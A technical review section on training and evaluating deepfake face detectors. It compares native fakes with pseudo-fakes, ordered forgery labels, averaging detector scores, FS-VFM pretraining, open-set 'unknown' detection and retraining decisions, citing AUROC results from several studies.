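In the first careful test of training on both native fakes and pseudo-fakes, the combination worked less well on other datasets than pseudo-fakes alone. This is surprising because native fakes contain generator traces that simple editing cannot imitate, and pseudo-fakes make a network less dependent on any one generator, so training on both should work better than training on either. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?*, trained EfficientNet-B4 on FF++ and tested it on two versions of Celeb-DF and the preview of the Deepfake Detection Challenge. With pseudo-fakes alone, a mix of self-blended images and blends of two people's faces, the mean AUROC for single frames was 80.7%. Adding the native fakes lowered it to 78.1%, although the score on FF++ itself rose from 81.0% to 93.5%.

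Based on the published scores, training on native fakes alone gave 75.6% on the same three datasets, so the mixture scored between native fakes alone and pseudo-fakes alone. The result also depends on the test sets. On nine further sets in the appendix, simple mixing averaged 79.7% and pseudo-fakes alone 78.5%. Most of that lead came from fakes made with the program UniFace, on which mixing scored 84.5% and pseudo-fakes alone 67.5%. Pseudo-fakes alone still did better on six of the nine sets. The native fakes evidently contain useful evidence, but this network did not use it reliably.

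### Ordering the training data

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the network had jumbled the different kinds of fake together in its feature space. Their remedy arranges the training images by how much evidence of forgery they contain, with three yes-or-no labels that accumulate:

| Training image | Blending | Two identities | Generator traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-blended | 1 | 0 | 0 |
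| Blend of two people | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deepfake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training then works as follows:

1. Put all four versions of the same video frame in one batch.
2. Compute the features F of each image, and train three small classifiers to predict the three labels from F.
3. Expand the three predictions to the size of F, multiply the two, and train a final classifier on the result to decide between real and fake.
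4. After two epochs, start mixing the features of neighbouring rows in a random proportion α, so that F_mix = α·F_a + (1 − α)·F_b, and mix their labels in the same proportion. Halfway between a self-blended image and a blend of two people, the labels are 1, 0.5 and 0.
5. Add noise to the features of each row, and train a few extra layers to turn them into the features of the next row.

Step 4 only mixes neighbours because a mixture of authentic and deepfake features would create a shortcut past the two stages in between.

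The full method averaged 85.5% on the three datasets. The average dropped to 84.7% without step 5 and to 83.4% without the mixing in step 4. Without the loss on the three labels, it fell to 80.9%, about the same as with pseudo-fakes alone. Replacing the cumulative labels with four separate classes gave 82.3%. A version without native fakes reached 82.5%, so native fakes added about three points when the network was trained with ordered labels.

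In FF++, only the DeepFakes program fits all three labels. The second label is wrong for the reenactments, which are half of the native fakes, and the third is wrong for FaceSwap, which uses no neural network. The method worked anyway, which suggests the rough order matters more than each label's literal meaning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the order assumes deepfakes are easier to recognise than blends, and that better generators may make this false.

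Cheng and colleagues also had a weak baseline. Scored by video on Celeb-DF-v2, their finished ordered method reached 92.5%, below the 93.2% that Shiohara and Yamasaki had reported for self-blended images alone. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 73.6% on Celeb-DF++ for the ordered method and 73.4% for the original self-blended detector. The ordered method has a clearer lead on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, at 77.0% to 72.4%. It repairs the damage from mixing, but on two of these three datasets it has little or no advantage over well-executed training on self-blended images.

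### Simple mixing with a pretrained encoder

Perception Encoder, by contrast, improved when Yermakov and colleagues simply added self-blended images to FF++ as fakes. The ablations for TwinD, which used simple blends through a round mask as pseudo-fakes, also suggest that mixing helps. The table shows mean AUROCs, some of them calculated from the published results.

| Network and number of test datasets | Native fakes only | Pseudo-fakes only | Both, simply mixed |
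|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, 3 | 75.6% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder, 14 | 88.8% | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| Perception Encoder with TwinD's training, 19 | 85.7% | 86.8% | 89.4% |

Adding pseudo-fakes to native fakes helped in all three rows. Adding native fakes to pseudo-fakes had mixed results, hurting EfficientNet and helping Perception Encoder by about three points.

One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet, a much smaller network, without the limits on trainable weights used for Perception Encoder. Training could therefore reshape its features around the four FF++ programs, as the jump to 93.5% on FF++ suggests. In the other two rows, training changed at most 2% of the weights, so the network mostly had to reuse its existing general features. A second reason is that EfficientNet scored five points lower when trained on native fakes alone than on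 pseudo-fakes alone, while Perception Encoder scored nearly the same with either.

The experiments also differ in their pseudo-fakes, test sets and scoring, and TwinD's "native only" version was trained on fewer authentic faces than the others. Training Perception Encoder on Cheng and colleagues' mixture twice, once updating all its weights and once updating only its normalization layers, would show how much of the difference comes from the number of weights trained.

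### Averaging the outputs of several detectors

A designer can also train detectors separately and combine their scores. Yermakov and colleagues simply averaged the probabilities from finished detectors, which needs no further training. These are mean AUROCs over their 15 datasets:

| Detectors averaged | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| BlenD | 91.3% |
| FS-VFM | 90.0% |
| GenD with Perception Encoder (GenD-PE) | 90.4% |
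| BlenD and GenD-PE | 93.1% |
| BlenD and FS-VFM | 94.0% |
| BlenD, FS-VFM and GenD-PE | 94.0% |
| GenD with DINOv3 and GenD with CLIP | 91.9% |

BlenD and FS-VFM combined did better than either model alone on 13 of the 15 datasets. On the other two, the combination scored at most 0.4 points below BlenD.

The gain depends on how often the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose that two detectors' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that each separates fakes from authentic faces by m, and that their scores have a correlation of ρ within each class. Averaging leaves the separation at m but reduces the variance to (1 + ρ)/2. The separation in standard deviations becomes

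m · √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

If ρ is 1, averaging changes nothing. Applied to the means in the table, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.44 for BlenD and FS-VFM and 0.77 for the two versions of GenD. These values are rough because the formula assumes a single pair of normal distributions, while each mean covers 15 datasets. But they show why averaging with a weaker detector can help more than averaging with a stronger one, if the weaker one has a lower correlation with the original detector.

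Adding GenD-PE as a third member does not raise the average score because its gains and losses cancel out. It raises the score on Celeb-DF++ from 87.9% to 90.9% and on DeepSpeak v2.0 from 81.2% to 82.9%, but lowers it on KoDF from 94.6% to 92.8% and on RedFace from 81.4% to 80.1%. A team that mostly expects reenactments and talking heads might still benefit from adding it.

A plain average of the two detectors' scores can give too much influence to the detector with the more extreme probabilities. Replacing each score with its rank among the user's authentic calibration faces avoids this. The average then needs its own threshold, which the user can set on a separate set of authentic faces. If the user instead flags a face whenever either detector does, and each detector flags 1% of authentic faces, the false-positive rate can rise to 2%.

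### FS-VFM's training on authentic faces

FS-VFM combines real-only and supervised training. Its encoder first learns from about three million unlabelled images of authentic faces, then trains on the labelled videos of FF++.

In the first stage, a program divides each face into regions such as the eyes, nose, mouth and hair, and cuts the image into small square patches. It hides 75% of the patches, including all of one randomly chosen region and an equal share of each of the others. The network has to restore the missing pixels. Visible patches in the partly hidden regions help it learn that texture is consistent within a region, while it has to infer the fully hidden region from the rest of the face.

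A second copy of the encoder receives the complete image. The first copy has to produce a similar summary from the visible quarter, which teaches it to relate details to the whole face. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's. The full loss is

L = L_pixels + 0.007 · L_region + 0.1 · L_summary,

where L_region is the extra error in the fully hidden region and L_summary is the negative cosine similarity between the two summaries. Unlike many similar methods, this one does not push different people's faces apart. Wang and colleagues thought that doing so might keep the network from learning what authentic faces have in common.

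In the second stage, FS-VFM adds one linear layer and trains the whole network on FF++. The largest version averaged 91.8% on five other datasets, compared with 79.7% for CLIP and 81.4% for a network pretrained on general photographs with random masking. This comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage because all the networks had every weight retrained, which GenD found to be by far the worst way to adapt CLIP. FS-VFM still scored 86.4% when its encoder was frozen and only a small added module was trained, which is a fairer sign of what the first stage contributes.

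BlenD and FS-VFM therefore learn different things. BlenD was trained only to recognise blending, while FS-VFM is less sensitive to blending than the other detectors trained on FF++. FS-VFM also does better than BlenD on programs that paste nothing back, scoring 79.7% on MEMO's avatars and 70.7% on LivePortrait's, more than 15 points higher in both cases.

Pretraining only partly explains why BlenD and FS-VFM combine well. Averaging BlenD with any of the three versions of GenD gives between 93.1% and 93.3%, and provides at least two-thirds of the gain from averaging it with FS-VFM. All of these other models were trained on native FF++ fakes and BlenD was not, so the difference in training data probably accounts for much of the benefit.

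The first stage also doesn't make FS-VFM reliable on fully synthetic faces. After training on face swaps from just one program, it averaged 93.8% on images from 13 diffusion models, but it averaged only 65.7% on the five fully synthetic datasets in the TwinD comparison. Adding BlenD is unlikely to close that gap.

### Reporting unknown forgeries

Some detectors can report a face as "unknown", rather than "real" or "known fake", when it does not fit any class from training well enough. This approach, called open-set detection, applies the idea behind one-class detection to several classes at once.

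*Beyond Deepfake vs Real* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to group images by class, with extra weight on pairs of authentic faces because these tend to scatter. The method then freezes the encoder, trains a classifier on top, and sets a threshold for each class from the classifier's confidence on correctly classified training images. It labels a new face "unknown" if the classifier's confidence reaches none of the thresholds.

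Bahavan and colleagues left the fakes from one FF++ program at a time out of training, then measured how well the detector separated them from all the known classes. The AUROC was 82.3% for NeuralTextures, 74.0% for Face2Face, 71.9% for DeepFakes and 56.7% for FaceSwap, although another table in the paper gives 67.8% for FaceSwap. An ordinary Xception classifier scored between 46.7% and 59.9%. On Celeb-DF-v2, the new detector reached 69.5%, below the 73.7% listed for Xception. They attribute its weakness on new datasets to changes in the authentic footage, which can make real faces look unfamiliar to the detector too.

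Cai, Gernon and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Face Forgery Detection via Dual-Level Evidence Collection*, set a harder task, in which a whole category of fakes is missing from training. Their detector, DLED, has one branch for the image and one for its frequencies. Each branch collects evidence for every known class, and the detector combines the two. The uncertainty is

u = 1 / (1 + e),

where e is the largest amount of evidence for any class. A face is "unknown" if u exceeds a threshold that keeps 95% of the training images in the predicted class.

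When DLED had not trained on a given type of fake, it labelled as unknown 33.6% of face swaps, 34.9% of reenactments, 34.7% of fully synthetic faces, and 82.2% of the group containing edited faces and fakes made with several techniques. The average was 46.4%, compared with 25.7% for the image branch alone and 30.2% for the frequency branch alone.

DLED can fail to label a new fake "unknown" and still classify it as fake. When Cai and colleagues measured only whether DLED correctly classified each face as real or fake, its accuracy was 85.4%. It must therefore have classified many new fakes as known ones, which is harmless if the user treats all fakes alike.

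They also tested real-only detectors as the first stage of such a system. OC-FakeDect found 11.7% of the new fakes, and a self-blended detector found 1.4%. These results are weak evidence about real-only training, because the task was to separate new fakes from known fakes as well as from authentic faces. A detector that gives every fake a high score can't do that, because its threshold has to be high enough that 95% of the known fakes fall below it, and most new fakes then fall below it too.

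### Adding one part at a time

TwinD's ablations are a good example of how to test whether a combined system needs all its parts. Yermakov and colleagues trained every version with three random seeds and changed one thing at a time. When they removed one kind of fake, they replaced it with more of the others to keep the amount of training the same. They also marked differences no larger than the variation between seeds. The figures are changes in AUROC, in percentage points.

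| Part removed | Composited datasets | Fully synthetic datasets | All 19 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native FF++ fakes | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Simple blends | −5.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | +0.4 | −18.1 | −6.7 |

The reconstructions are essential for detecting fully synthetic faces and useless for composited ones, and the reverse is true of the simple blends. An overall mean across both types of fake would have hidden this difference.

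A team building its own system could proceed in this order:

1. Choose the test sets first, with composited and fully synthetic fakes from programs that will never enter training, and authentic faces from the same sources. Set some programs aside for one final test.
2. Train a pretrained encoder on varied authentic faces and self-blended images, adjusting only a small part of its weights. This is the baseline.
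3. Add native fakes, each with its original. Keep them only if results improve on programs outside the training data. A higher score on the training dataset proves nothing, as EfficientNet's rise to 93.5% showed.
4. Add reconstructions from an autoencoder if fully synthetic faces matter, and check that composited fakes have not become harder to detect.
5. Average in a second detector with different training. Compare the pair with the better of its members, at the false-positive rate the team intends to use.
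6. Add an "unknown" outcome only if someone will examine the faces it reports.

For each step, the team should compare the versions dataset by dataset. The mean difference should be at least about twice its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of datasets. By this test, adding FS-VFM to BlenD is worthwhile, with a mean gain of 2.7 points and a standard error of 0.8, but adding GenD-PE to that pair is not, since the mean gain is 0.0 points with a standard error of 0.3. The test treats the datasets as independent, which makes it too easy to pass when several share footage. Trying many combinations also makes it likely that one will look good by luck. The best combination in the Alpha Blending study uses four detectors and scores 94.2%, too little above the pair's 94.0% to justify twice the computation.

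### When a new generator calls for retraining

A rise in "unknown" reports is weak evidence of a new generator. Suppose a detector wrongly reports 5% of familiar faces as unknown and correctly reports 34% of the fakes from a new generator as unknown. If that generator makes 1,000 of the 100,000 faces checked in a day, the number of "unknown" reports rises from 5,000 to 5,290. A slight change in the cameras could easily cause a similar rise.

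Unknown generators are especially hard to detect when they are closely related to known ones. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested general images from 17 known and 10 unknown generators and reported a mean AUROC of 89.6% for separating the two groups. But fine-tuned versions of known generators were the hardest to identify as unknown, and Midjourney 6, DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 were largely mistaken for known generators.

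The best evidence on whether the detector needs new training data comes from testing it on confirmed fakes from the new program. It needs new data if it catches far fewer of these than of older fakes, even after recalibration on current authentic faces. An AUROC near or below 50% is an even stronger sign. With 100 fakes, a true-positive rate near 50% has a standard error of five points, so a drop of 15 points would be clear. With ten fakes, the standard error is 16 points, so only a near-total failure would be clear.

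A handful of the new fakes may be enough to adapt a supervised detector, but the team should repeat the full set of tests afterwards. When Yermakov and colleagues replaced the autoencoder that produces TwinD's reconstructions with the one from LTX-2, results improved by up to 7.6 points in eight of ten tests on the DF26 clips, but fell by as much as 27.5 points on another collection of fully synthetic videos.
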